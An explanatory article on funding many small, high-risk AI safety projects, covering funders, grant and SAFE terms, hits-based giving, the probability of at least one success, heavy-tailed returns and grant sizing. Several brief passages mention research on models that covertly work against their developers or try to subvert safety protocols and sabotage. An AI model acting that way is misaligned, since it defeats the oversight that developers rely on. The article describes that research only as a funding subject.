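# Funding many small, high-risk AI safety projects: portfolio size, concentration and tolerance of failure

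## What is a portfolio of early-stage AI safety projects?

AI safety is the research, engineering and policy work that aims to stop artificial intelligence systems, especially the most capable ones, from doing serious harm. People might use a model to design a pathogen or break into a computer network, or a system might pursue goals its developers never meant to give it. The companies that build AI do much of this work. Small outside organisations also do a good deal of it, funded mostly by philanthropists, governments and a few specialist investors.

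A funder's portfolio is everything it backs, judged as a whole, so a year with ten disappointments and one large success may still be a good one. An early-stage project is a team or organisation with little or no track record, usually seeking its first or second round of funding.

These teams do different kinds of work. Research groups look for ways to make AI systems reliable, or to contain the ones that aren't. Redwood Research, for example, works on safety protocols that stay effective even if a model tries to subvert them. Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. In late 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four of them access to its internal models and data. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will check whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards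 would detect it. Policy organisations advise governments, run polls and brief the press. Start-ups sell tools. One of them, Theorem, develops software to prove mathematically that AI-written code does what it should. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) records that Theorem began as a research nonprofit and is now a company backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator.

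The grants can be small. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants totalling a little over $1m. The smallest, $63,000, went to the EvalEval Coalition for a public dashboard where policymakers can compare test results across models and laboratories. Apart Research got $200,000 for a team that measures how readily models manipulate people. The EU's AI Office needs this work for its enforcement. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, got $100,000 for polling and communications.

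Funders expect a fair number of such projects to fail, and they can fail in several ways. Some close when the money runs out. Others survive for years without producing anything that others use, and these can keep absorbing grants, whereas a closure at least frees the money. A project can also change purpose. Forbes India's *Change agents* recounts that in 2017 the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna put $30 million into OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI has since become one of the largest AI developers and a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose named in its charter alongside shareholders' interests). Elon Musk, among others, has accused it of drifting from its mission. Whether that grant failed depends on what one thinks of OpenAI, though a funder who counted only survival and growth would call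 it a success.

### Grants, shares and SAFEs

Three engineers might want $100,000 to build software that monitors AI agents for signs of sabotage. They could take the money in any of three forms.

A team that receives a $100,000 grant doesn't have to repay it, and the funder owns no part of what the team builds. The funder may still attach conditions. For example, it can pay for only one part of the work, or promise a second payment if the team reaches a milestone.

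With equity, the team forms a company and an investor buys new shares in it at a price both sides agree on. If they value the company at $1.9m before the investment, adding $100,000 makes it worth $2m, so the investor gets 5%. If another firm later buys the company for $40m, that stake would bring in $2m, or less if the company had diluted it by issuing shares to other investors.

It is hard to agree on a price for a company that consists of three people and a prototype. A SAFE (simple agreement for future equity) lets an investor pay now and receive shares later, usually when a bigger investor sets a price. To reward the early risk, the contract often has a cap, which is the highest company value at which the early money can convert into shares. The terms in the notice *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund* are $100,000 with a $10m cap, plus mentoring. If the next investor values the company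 at $20m, the SAFE converts as though the value were $10m, and the fund gets about 1% instead of 0.5%. If the next investor values it at $5m, the cap has no effect and the fund gets about 2%. These percentages leave out dilution by the new investor's own shares. If the company closes without finding another investor, the fund will probably get nothing.

Suppose the engineers discover a reliable sign of sabotage and publish it, and every AI company adopts it for free. The grantmaker gets the public benefit it paid for. The shareholder gets the same benefit but makes no money, so it might have preferred that the team sell the discovery.

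Some funders make investments as well as grants. Coefficient Giving, the largest grantmaker in the field, holds investments in AI and biosecurity companies and has promised future equity from them to a malaria charity, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

### From venture capital to hits-based giving

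The practice of funding many young organisations while expecting most to achieve little comes from venture capital, in which investors buy early shares in start-ups. Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, wrote in his 2012 essay *Black Swan Farming* that a very few companies bring in nearly all the profit, so an investor's main task is to invest in those few.

Holden Karnofsky applied the idea to charity in a 2016 essay, "Hits-based giving", which set out the approach of Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker he was then running (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025). A hit is a project whose value is many times its cost. Karnofsky started from expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by probability. He counted a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths as exactly as good as a $1 million grant with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance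 of preventing 5,000 deaths, since 0.1 × 5,000 = 500. This makes him risk-neutral, meaning that he cared about the expected result and not about its spread. On this view, a funder may back work that is "more than 90% likely to fail" if the potential benefit is large enough.

So far this shows only that risk is no objection, so Karnofsky offered three further arguments for seeking it out. First, a single philanthropic success could make up for a long list of failures. The Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research led to the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving over a billion lives, and Katharine McCormick paid for the early research behind the contraceptive pill. Second, he argued that philanthropists are better placed than others to take long shots because they answer to neither voters nor shareholders. Third, he pointed to venture capital, where a few large successes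 already produce most of the returns.

He concluded that a funder looking for hits should not insist on strong evidence, a high chance of success or agreement among experts, since each of these requirements would tend to exclude the biggest hits. The funder can still rely on deep knowledge of the field and consider the best and worst plausible cases for each grant.

The historical argument is the weakest of the three. People remember the Green Revolution because it worked, and nobody has a matching list of bold grants that failed and were forgotten. Karnofsky acknowledged possible survivorship bias in a footnote, but replied that he had not picked his examples from a huge number of philanthropists. That eases the concern a little, but a funder still can't tell from it how often to expect a hit. Within a year, Wildeford (2016) raised that question in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*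 and offered $1,500 to anyone who would study it.

The analogy with venture capital is also imperfect because safety funders get less feedback. An investor eventually learns which companies succeeded from what buyers pay for the shares. Prevented catastrophes have no market price, so a safety funder may never learn which of its grants mattered, and errors in its estimates go uncorrected. Few people can tell a 5% chance of success from a 10% chance by reading a proposal, but the difference can change which grant is better. If the true chance in Karnofsky's second grant is 5% instead of 10%, the expected number of deaths prevented falls from 500 to 250, and the certain grant is twice as good.

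His old organisation has since come to share some of this worry. Coefficient Giving's current statement, *Hits-Based Giving*, keeps the example of the 500 deaths but adds that the staff suspect their estimates err towards optimism, and that failed bets have real costs, which together can be a practical reason to prefer the safer option. They now expect many grants to perform about as well as forecast, and a few successes to account for a disproportionate share of the good. They also refuse projects for which they can't say what success would look like. They acknowledge that many of the science projects they fund finish their research without materially advancing the field, and that others stall.

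### The funders in late 2026

Coefficient Giving is far larger than any other funder. Most of its money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna, whose foundation, Good Ventures, held about $10 billion in late 2025, according to Observer. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion likely in 2026. The funder committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025. Its biggest grants now include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation; more than $70 million over two years for Redwood; and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the technology. Yet it still looks for beginners, most recently through a call for founders named Project Tailwind, and some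 of its best-known grantees started very small. One is MATS, a training programme that now takes around 100 researchers per cohort. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its first grant to what became MATS was $250,000 in 2019, when a few people at Stanford ran the programme as a side project.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is the most convenient guide to the smaller funders, though the digest's compiler warns that many of the figures are best guesses and that some money appears in two rows. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, through a structured procedure called the S-process. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes small grants to individuals, independent researchers and new projects, but it is in a transitional period and has not published a payout report for a long time. Manifund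 is an open website where anyone can read the proposals. Regrantors, who are individuals with their own budgets, choose many of the grants. Examples on the site range from $5,000 to $150,000.

Governments and AI developers also fund outside research, sometimes jointly. The UK's AI Security Institute created the Alignment Project, a research fund to which OpenAI added $7.5 million in February 2026. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that the fund totals over £27 million and that OpenAI says its money does not influence which projects are selected. Four developers (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and several philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023. Its first manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, took over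 the fund. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, who share more than $5 million. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers credits for the developer's model-training service, Tinker, rather than cash, to people who study the safety of models that anyone can download.

Specialist venture funds, such as the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund and Halcyon, buy stakes in companies whose products are meant to make AI safer. Another, Juniper Ventures, raised its first fund in 2024, and its second includes $2.5 million from DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment. One of the second fund's first three investments is Apollo Research, which will examine OpenAI's models and has also received a grant from the AI Safety Fund, which OpenAI helped to pay for. In so small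 a field, it is hard to find money with no connection to the companies under examination, though this overlap doesn't show that anyone has distorted a result.

The averages in the table are simple divisions of a year's money by the number of grants.

| Funder | Money for AI safety | Size of one grant or stake | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351m–$400m in 2025; over $1bn expected in 2026 | about $1.8m on average in 2025; largest $160m | Coefficient Giving; *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* |
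| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m in 2025; $20m–$40m planned for 2026 | about $390,000 on average | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $3m a year | $5,000–$200,000 | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* |
| Manifund | $6m in 2025; about the same in 2026 | about $26,000 on average | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* |
| OpenAI Foundation | none in 2025; perhaps $250m in 2026 | no settled pattern | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* |
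| Alignment Project | over £27m in total | £50,000–£1m | Business Today |
| AI Safety Fund | over $10m in total | about $450,000 on average (latest group) | Frontier Model Forum |
| Thinking Machines Lab | credits, not cash | up to $50,000 in credits | Thinking Machines Lab |
| Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund | total not public | $100,000 for about 1% at the cap | *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund* |

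Several of these figures are pledges rather than money already spent. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, is the extreme case. In October 2025 it pledged $25 billion for health and "AI resilience" combined, and in March 2026 its chair said it would spend at least $1 billion that year across all its programmes. By comparison, Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that it paid out about $7.6 million in 2024 and granted $40.5 million to 208 nonprofits in 2025. The 2025 grants went to community organisations, as did the $50 million for 163 nonprofits announced in the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). Neither set of grants funds AI safety work in the usual sense. The $250 million in the table is the bulletin's extrapolation from $130 million of announced grants and the $1 billion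 plan.

Coefficient's figures are firmer, but they too are commitments. A three-year grant is paid out over three years, so projects may receive well under $1 billion in 2026.

The rows of the bulletin add up to roughly $0.55 billion for the whole field in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. Coefficient estimated in 2025 that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion a year, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024, which implies $450–750 million for 2024. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, because the largest funder doubled its giving in 2025, yet the bulletin's total for that year is within the range implied for 2024. The most likely explanation is that people define "AI safety" differently, with some including policy and biosecurity and others excluding them. An annual figure could easily be wrong by half in either direction.

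Funding for AI safety is clearly growing, but its current level is much less certain. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a careers guide from 80,000 Hours, a charity that Coefficient funds, estimates that the field received around $9 million in 2017 and less than $5 billion in total philanthropic funding up to mid-2026. If those figures and the bulletin's are right, a large share of all the money ever given to AI safety will have arrived in 2026. Funding may grow further, since Coefficient's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy for all causes. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, stresses that this depends on Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares.

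A new funder with $10 million has to decide how many projects to back, how much to give each, and what to ask in return. The first two decisions are linked. At Manifund's average grant size, the money would cover about 390 grants, compared with 25 at SFF's and five or six at Coefficient's. Existing practice is no guide, since respected funders' average grants differ by a factor of about 70. In return, the funder could ask for nothing, a published result, a milestone before the next payment, or a share of the company.

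## How many projects must a funder back to expect a success?

If each project has a 4% chance of becoming a hit, roughly the rate in venture capital, a funder who backs 25 of them will get one hit on average (25 × 0.04 = 1). Some such portfolios will contain three hits, but more than a third will contain none.

### The chance of at least one hit

Write p for the chance that a project becomes a hit, so that it misses with probability 1 − p. If the projects are independent, meaning that the fate of one carries no information about the fate of another, the chance that two both miss is (1 − p)², and the chance that all n miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. In every other case the funder has at least one hit:

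P(at least one hit) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each project independently has a 4% chance of success, five projects will all fail about 82% of the time (0.96⁵ ≈ 0.82). The chance that every project fails drops to 36% with 25 projects and 2% with 100.

To reach a target chance c of at least one hit, a funder needs n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p) projects, rounded up, where p is each project's chance of being a hit. With p = 0.04, a 90% chance requires ln 0.1 / ln 0.96 ≈ 56.4, so 57 projects. The first 17 projects give an even chance, the next 40 raise it to 90%, and the last nine percentage points to 99% take another 56.

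A funder with $10 million could make 57 grants of about $175,000, which is nearly seven times Manifund's average grant and less than half of SFF's. This calculation makes two doubtful assumptions: that a project's chance of success stays at 4% however small the grant, and that the 57th project on the list is as good as the first. If projects tend to fail together, the chance of at least one success is also lower than the formula gives.

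### Why size alone leaves the average unchanged

If a hit returns 50 times its cost and every other project returns nothing, a dollar spent on any one project returns 0.04 × $50 = $2 on average. The expected return on a portfolio is the average of the expected returns on its parts, so it is $2 per dollar whether the funder backs five projects, 25 or 100.

The spread of returns narrows as the number of projects grows. With five equal grants, a single hit returns $10 for every dollar in the whole portfolio, but the usual return is zero. With 100 grants, each hit adds only 50 cents per dollar, and the average is four hits. The funder gets back less than it spent in about 82% of cases with five projects, 36% with 25 and 9% with 100. The standard deviation of the return, a common measure of spread, is about 4.4 with five projects, 2.0 with 25 and 1.0 with 100. It is inversely proportional to the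 square root of the number of projects, so halving it takes four times as many.

On these assumptions, adding projects doesn't raise expected impact per dollar, so a risk-neutral funder has no reason to prefer 100 projects to five. People often recommend large portfolios to hits-based givers as though it did. There may be other good reasons to dislike a wide spread of possible outcomes.

Other assumptions would change the average. It falls as the portfolio grows if each extra project is worse than the last, if every grant takes staff time to assess, or if the money per team drops below what the team needs for its work. It also falls if successes overlap, because two teams that independently find the same way to detect sabotage produce less than twice the value of one. But a funder that learns from its early grants, or that can put more money into the projects that go well, may do better per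 dollar by starting with many projects. Correlation between projects changes the spread of outcomes but not the average.

All of this assumes that every success is equally valuable. Real successes vary in value, and if they vary enough, the average becomes an unreliable guide to what a portfolio will return.

### The mathematics of heavy tails

The usual model is the Pareto distribution, the simplest power law. If the smallest possible outcome is m, the chance that a project's outcome X exceeds some larger value x is

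P(X > x) = (m / x)ᵃ

The tail exponent is a, and a smaller a means a heavier tail. If m = 1 (a project worth exactly its cost) and a = 1.3, about one project in 20 is worth more than 10 times its cost, and about one in 400 is worth more than 100 times its cost. Under a bell curve with a comparable middle, projects worth more than 100 times their cost would essentially never occur.

The mean is a·m / (a − 1), which here is 4.3, but it is finite only if a is above 1. To see why, split the outcomes into tenfold bands: 1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on. Each band's values are ten times as large as the previous band's and 10ᵃ times as rare, so its contribution to the mean is 10¹⁻ᵃ times the previous one. The contributions shrink and add up to a finite number only if a is above 1. The variance depends on squared values, so it is finite only if a is above 2. Here a is 1.3, so the variance is infinite.

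The largest outcome among n projects is roughly m·n^(1/a), the level that one project in n exceeds. With a = 1.3, this is about 6m for ten projects, 35m for 100 and 200m for 1,000. A larger portfolio therefore tends to include outcomes of a size that is unlikely in a small one, and those outcomes make up much of the mean.

This is why a funder with one small portfolio will usually get less than the expected return. The median project is worth 1.7 times its cost, compared with a mean of 4.3. In half of all portfolios of ten, no project is worth more than 8 times its cost, and the average return across that unlucky half is about 2.2. The unlucky half averages about 3.0 for portfolios of 100 and about 3.5 for portfolios of 1,000. The expected return is 4.3 at every size, because the lucky half makes up the difference.

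The square-root rule also fails here. With a = 1.3, halving the typical gap between a portfolio's return and the mean takes about 20 times as many projects, instead of four times as many.

If a is below 1, the largest outcome and the total both grow faster than the number of projects. With a = 0.9, a portfolio ten times as large typically has an average return nearly 30% higher. This is the only case in which size alone seems to improve the return per dollar, and a much-discussed argument about start-up investing depends on a being below 1.

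Many authors quote a different exponent, α, which describes how fast the probability density falls and equals a + 1. The mean is finite only if α is above 2. Reaction Wheel (2015), a blog on venture investing, lists values of α of about 1.8 for the intensity of wars, 2.3 for the populations of American cities and 3.7 for book sales.

### What happened to venture investments

The 4% comes from Correlation Ventures, an investment firm that studied more than 21,000 financings from 2004 to 2013. Levine (2014), in *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think*, compared the firm's findings with the investors' rule of thumb that a third of investments fail, a third return the money and a third do well. The rule was too optimistic. Nearly two thirds of the financings failed to return the capital, and only about 4% returned more than ten times as much, according to Levine (2019) in *The Markets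 Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much*.

Most of that 4% is near the bottom of the range. According to the memo *The Tail That Wags the Dog*, 2.5% of financings returned 10 to 20 times the money, 1% returned 20 to 50 times, and 0.5% returned 50 times or more. The 4% chance of a fiftyfold return in the example is therefore about eight times the rate in the venture record. At 0.5%, a funder would need 460 projects for a 90% chance of one such hit, and those hits alone would return an average of 25 cents per dollar invested.

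Each financing in the sample is one round of investment, so a company that raised money four times can appear four times. The sample also leaves out companies that were still private, since Correlation describes the companies as ones "exiting over the last decade", as quoted in Wccftech's *VCs Lose a Lot of Money Hunting for the 10x Return*. AVC's *The Hit Rate* (2019) explains that Correlation uses "hit rate" to mean the share of invested dollars that returned tenfold or more, rather than the share of projects. The two are close here, since just under 4% of the dollars did so.

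Horsley Bridge, which invests in venture funds, has a longer record, covering just over 7,000 investments that those funds made between 1985 and 2014. Evans reports in *In praise of failure* that about half returned less than they cost, while the 6% that returned at least ten times their cost produced 60% of all returns. These odds are somewhat better than Correlation's, perhaps because Horsley Bridge chose the funds.

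The best funds in this record had more losing deals than good funds, but their winners were much larger. a16z's *Performance Data and the Babe Ruth Effect in Venture Capital* reports that deals returning at least ten times the money invested averaged around 20 times in good funds and almost 70 times in great ones. But a fund can't choose to have larger winners, and we can't separate skill from luck in this data. If returns are heavy-tailed, some funds will hold a very large winner by chance and look great afterwards.

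### Othman's case for backing every credible deal

AngelList is a platform through which investors buy small stakes in start-ups. Abe Othman, then its head of data science, used its records to argue in *Startup Growth and Venture Returns* (2019) that investors should put money into every credible deal at the seed stage, usually a company's first substantial funding round. He reasoned that anyone who picks among deals will sooner or later miss the best one, and will then do worse than someone who bought them all.

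The paper's conclusion came from a theoretical model that Othman fitted to data on about 3,000 start-ups. In the model, companies grow fastest when young, and seed investors have the longest time to compound that growth. After a little over five years, the returns on winning seed investments follow a power law with α below 2, so their mean is infinite. Othman said in Kauffman Fellows' *Venture Returns With Abe Othman of AngelList* (2019) that picking more investments raises the expected return under such a distribution, unlike under almost any other. Strictly, the expected return would be infinite even with one investment, but the typical average return rises with the number of investments. He added that the argument holds whether 10% or 90% of the deals lose money. In simulations that he left out of the paper, investing in everything beat 90–95% of investors over ten years, even when those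 investors had some skill.

The result is strong, but it depends heavily on the word "credible". Othman conceded to Kauffman Fellows that in the paper it meant past winning seed deals on AngelList, which doesn't help someone looking at new ones. He suggested asking whether some attainable version of the company could raise its next round from a venture capitalist. He also warned in the paper against funding everyone. In a passage quoted by the OC Startup Council, a group for start-up investors, he worried that a promise to back every new company would create a huge number of money-losing ones. A grantmaker who promised to fund every AI safety proposal would have the same problem.

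Tringas, in *On Indexing*, objects that AngelList's data aren't neutral, because its users are mostly looking for the next Uber. He also notes that the published return figures omit the losing half of the deals. By his rough correction, the median investment returns less than its cost and the mean only slightly more. If so, buying everything beats picking but is still a poor investment. Tringas has a stake in the argument, because he runs a fund that backs companies aiming for early profits. But he makes a good point that funders partly cause the heavy tails in returns. Investors who push a company to hire fast and spend its money within 18 months make both a huge success and a collapse more likely.

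The most serious problem came from Othman's own later paper, *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital* (2020), which fitted a power law directly to the profitable deals among 1,808 early investments, valued as of June 2019, and got α of about 2.3. That is a tail exponent of 1.3, about as uneven as the populations of American cities. The mean is then finite, and on this evidence a larger portfolio doesn't by itself raise the expected return. Othman remarked that α below 2 would have the unsettling implication that any early investment is worth making at any price. The two results don't flatly contradict each other, since the 2020 sample included investments only a year old and the model needs five years to produce its infinite mean. Most of the 2020 values were also estimates from companies' latest funding rounds rather than money investors had received.

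Even with a finite mean, most small portfolios did worse than the whole market. The investor Peter Thiel had advised funds to hold seven or eight companies. Othman drew thousands of random portfolios of ten from the 1,808 investments and compared each with the market, meaning an equal stake in all 1,808. The market beat 66% of the small portfolios before fees and 74% after fees on both sides. The most common result for a portfolio of ten was a small gain, well below the market's, while the best of 50,000 draws returned about 19 times the money. Because the portfolios were random, their expected return before fees was the same as the market's, so holding fewer companies lowered the typical return but not the average.

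Another AngelList study, *How Portfolio Size Affects Early-Stage Venture Returns* (Koh and Othman, 2020), offers possible evidence of a penalty for small portfolios. Among 10,665 real investors, those with five or fewer investments had a median return of 0% a year, compared with 9.1% for those with more. The mean annual return also rose by about 0.07 percentage points for each extra company, which Koh and Othman took as support for an infinite mean. They acknowledged that better investors may also make more investments, which could explain the results instead.

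A third explanation, which requires neither skill nor an infinite mean, is that Koh and Othman averaged annual rates of return, and these are not proportional to the money returned. Suppose an investment has an even chance of returning tenfold or nothing after five years. The annual rate is then either +58% or −100%, an average of −21%. If an investor splits the money between two such independent investments, the average annual rate rises to about +9%, although the expected final sum is the same. Spreading money across more investments should therefore raise the average rate whenever heavy losses are possible, so a rising rate can't show that larger portfolios make more money per dollar invested.

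Returns may not follow a power law. Othman rejected the main alternative, the log-normal distribution, because a return above 100 times would be almost impossible under the one that best fitted his data. A log-normal arises when a value goes through many random percentage changes, and its mean and variance are always finite. But an earlier draft by Cochrane, an economist, found that it described venture returns well. Returns are easiest to observe when a company goes public or is bought, and Cochrane (2005) found that correcting for this bias cut the estimated mean return from 698% to 59% and the standard deviation from 3,282% to 107%.

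Othman has since narrowed his claim. In *Are "Consensus" Seed Rounds Better?* (2025), he wrote that the quality of start-ups falls as investors go down the list, and that below a certain threshold the winners no longer follow a power law with α below 2, so investing more broadly stops raising returns. But the same study, which covered more than 6,000 first rounds, still supports part of his original case. Investments that returned tenfold showed no pattern by entry price. The most expensive tenth of deals ranked fifth of ten in producing them, and the cheapest tenth ranked sixth. Since price reflects how promising the market thinks a company is, this is evidence that big winners are hard to pick in advance, at least at the prices investors had to pay.

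### Do venture hit rates apply to AI safety grants?

*Donors are holding AI wealth at enormous risk* (Lewars, 2026) applies the venture figures to philanthropy. Jack Lewars advises large donors, and he often meets people who say they tolerate high risk but make fewer than ten grants a year. He treats Correlation's rates of failure (two thirds) and tenfold return (4%) as "reasonable proxies for grantmaking" and points out that, at a 4% hit rate, a donor who makes five grants has an 82% chance of no big hit. As a starting point, he suggests putting 70% of giving into well-evidenced charities, 20–30% into funds that make many risky grants, and up to 10% directly into long shots. He discloses that he runs a fund of the kind he recommends.

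The arithmetic is right, but it measures the donor's own chance of funding a success. If other people are also funding hundreds of AI safety grants, the field can have successes even if none of this donor's five grants is one of them, and five well-chosen grants may do as much expected good per dollar as fifty. When a reader asked Lewars why donors shouldn't give everything to the single opportunity with the highest expected value, he said that was defensible for a donor comfortable with doing so, but that he would still recommend spreading the money.

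The 4% is harder to defend. An investor's multiple depends on the price of the shares as well as on the company. Suppose two investors buy into the same start-up, one at a valuation of $5m and the other at $20m. If the company sells for $60m, then ignoring dilution, the first investor gets back 12 times their money, which counts as a hit, and the second gets back three times, which doesn't. Othman thinks founders with strong records capture most of the value of those records by charging more for their shares. A grantee with a strong record usually charges the funder only for salaries and computers, not for the expected benefit to the world. So the best grants may be better bargains than the best shares, and the hit rate could be higher than in venture capital. It could also be lower, since many research results that look useful don't change what AI developers do.

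The threshold for success is also hard to apply, because safety has no market price and two careful people might easily disagree by a factor of ten about what a grant was worth. A single tenfold success also wouldn't recover the cost of a large portfolio, since it would return less than a fifth of the total spent on 57 equal grants.

Grants can also do harm. A commenter on *High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, a forum essay that applied the Horsley Bridge data to giving, pointed out that a shareholder can lose no more than the investment, while a project meant to reduce catastrophic risk can increase it, for instance by speeding up a race between laboratories. The formula for the chance of at least one hit also applies to harmful projects. If 2% of projects did serious harm, a portfolio of 57 would have a 68% chance of including at least one. If each harmful project did as much harm as a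 hit does good, the expected return in the fiftyfold example would fall from $2 to $1 per dollar.

Nobody has measured how often AI safety projects succeed, so it makes more sense to consider a range of success rates than to borrow a single figure.

| Hit rate | No hit in 5 projects | No hit in 25 | No hit in 100 | Projects for a 50% chance of a hit | Projects for a 90% chance | Size of each grant from $10m at 90% |
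|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 78% | 37% | 69 | 230 | about $43,000 |
| 4% | 82% | 36% | 2% | 17 | 57 | about $175,000 |
| 10% | 59% | 7% | under 0.01% | 7 | 22 | about $455,000 |

The number of projects needed is almost inversely proportional to the hit rate, so an error in the estimated rate causes a roughly proportional error in the size of the portfolio. A funder who thinks the rate is 10% and wants a 90% chance of at least one hit will back 22 projects. If the rate is really 1%, those 22 projects have only a 20% chance of including a hit.

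A funder who is unsure of the success rate needs to back more projects than the average of its guesses would suggest. Suppose it considers rates of 1%, 4% and 10% equally likely. The average is 5%, and at that rate 45 projects would give a 90% chance of at least one success. But if the rate is actually 1%, all 45 will probably fail, and even guaranteed success at the other two rates would leave the overall chance below 90%. Averaged over the three possibilities, the funder needs 123 projects for a 90% chance.

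Even if everyone agreed on what counted as a hit, a funder would learn only slowly whether the 4% guess was right. At a true rate of 4%, there is a 13% chance that 50 projects produce no hits, so 50 misses would not prove that the guess was too optimistic.

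## Is it better to fund many small projects or a few large ones?

Splitting a budget among more projects usually changes the average return, because the good a dollar does usually depends on the size of the grant. A team's second million usually achieves less than its first, and its first $50,000 may achieve nothing if that isn't enough to hire anyone. So the choice between many small grants and a few large ones depends mostly on how fast returns fall within each project and how much it costs to add another.

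### The equal-marginal rule

A funder has divided its budget as well as it can when the last dollar does equal good in every project it funds. If the last dollar did more good in project A than in project B, the funder could do more good by moving a dollar from B to A. A project's average good per dollar can mislead funders, because a laboratory with an excellent average may have no good use for another $5m.

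Suppose a funder has $10m for two projects. With x million dollars, the better one produces 3√x units of value and the weaker one √x, so in both, four times the money produces only twice the value. The funder should give the better project $9m, which produces 3 × 3 = 9 units, and the weaker one $1m, which produces 1, for a total of 10. At that split, an extra $100,000 would add about 0.05 units in either project. Giving everything to the better project produces only 3√10 ≈ 9.5 units, because its tenth million adds about half as much value as the weaker project's first. An even split produces 3√5 + √5 ≈ 8.9.

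This assumes that the funder knows which project is better. If it can't tell and gives all its money to one at random, it gets 9.5 half the time and 3.2 the other half. The average is 6.3, well below the 8.9 from an even split.

### Fixed costs, minimum teams and the next-best project

Now suppose each funded project needs $1m for the funder's assessment, legal work, recruitment and equipment before any research begins. Backing both projects leaves $8m for research, which produces at most 8.9 however it is divided. Backing only the better one leaves $9m and produces 9.0.

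| How the funder divides $10m | Value with no fixed cost | Value if each funded project first costs $1m |
|---|---|---|
| All to the better project | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| $9m and $1m | 10.0 | 8.5 |
| $8.2m and $1.8m | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| $5m and $5m | 8.9 | 8.0 |

Funding one project is only slightly better than funding both, and small changes reverse the result. With any budget above $11m, or a fixed cost below about $910,000, it is again better to fund both. Funding one project is also better than an even split only if the funder picks the better project at least five times in six.

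A minimum team size is a more severe kind of fixed cost. If two teams each need $6m before they can do anything, a funder who gives each of them $5m gets nothing. Yet this division satisfies the rule that the last dollar should do equal good in both places. The rule is reliable only where each extra dollar does less good than the one before. If returns rise at first, the funder has to compare the total results of funding one team, the other, both or neither.

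With many projects to choose from, fixed costs also determine the best size of grant. Suppose there are plenty of equally good projects, each grant is g, an amount F of it goes on fixed costs, and the rest produces value in proportion to (g − F)ᵇ. The exponent b measures how slowly returns fall: at 0.5 we have the square root again, and at 1 they don't fall at all. The value per dollar is (g − F)ᵇ / g, which is greatest when

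g = F / (1 − b)

Suppose each project has a fixed cost of $1m and produces x^b units of output, where x is the money left after that cost, in millions of dollars. With b = 0.5, the best grant is twice the fixed cost, so a funder with $10m should fund five projects at $2m each. Together they would produce 5 units, compared with 3 from one $10m grant and none from ten $1m grants. With b = 0.8, the best grant is five times the fixed cost, and with b at 1 or above, the funder should put everything into one project.

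Real projects differ in quality, so a funder who starts with the best will find each new one worse than the last. If the best project produces √x, the next 0.8√x, the next 0.6√x and so on, the best number to back with $10m falls from five to three. A funder who backs more projects to improve its chance of at least one hit has to include weaker ones.

### What research funding shows about grant size

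Researchers can estimate the exponent b, at least for ordinary science. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, studied 374 Canadian university researchers in animal biology, chemistry, and ecology and evolution who held grants from the country's main science council in 2002. They compared each person's funding over four years with four measures of impact: papers published, citations to those papers, citations to the most-cited paper, and papers among roughly the top 5% in the field.

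Impact rose only weakly with funding, which explained between 3% and 28% of the variation between researchers, depending on the field and the measure. In animal biology, researchers with twice the funding published about 32% more papers (an estimated exponent of 0.40). In chemistry, they published about 79% more (an exponent of 0.84). Fortin and Currie concluded that many small grants produce more in total than a few big ones.

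Their results for top papers matter most to a funder looking for hits. A researcher with twice the average grant could expect 58% more citations for their top paper than one with an average grant. But that paper had 14% fewer citations on average than the better of the top papers from two researchers with average grants. Two small grants also yielded 20% more high-impact papers than one large grant. Researchers differ so much for reasons unrelated to money that funding a second researcher is worth more than doubling the first one's grant.

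The evidence for diminishing returns is less consistent than the headline finding implies. Only seven of the 12 main estimates of the exponent were significantly below 1. None of the estimates for total citations was, and the one for chemistry was 1.14. The results are better evidence that large grants have no advantage than that small grants have one. However, committees tend to give bigger grants to stronger scientists, so some of the apparent effect of money may be due to talent. Fortin and Currie found support for this, since researchers whose funding rose over the next four years did not, on average, become more productive.

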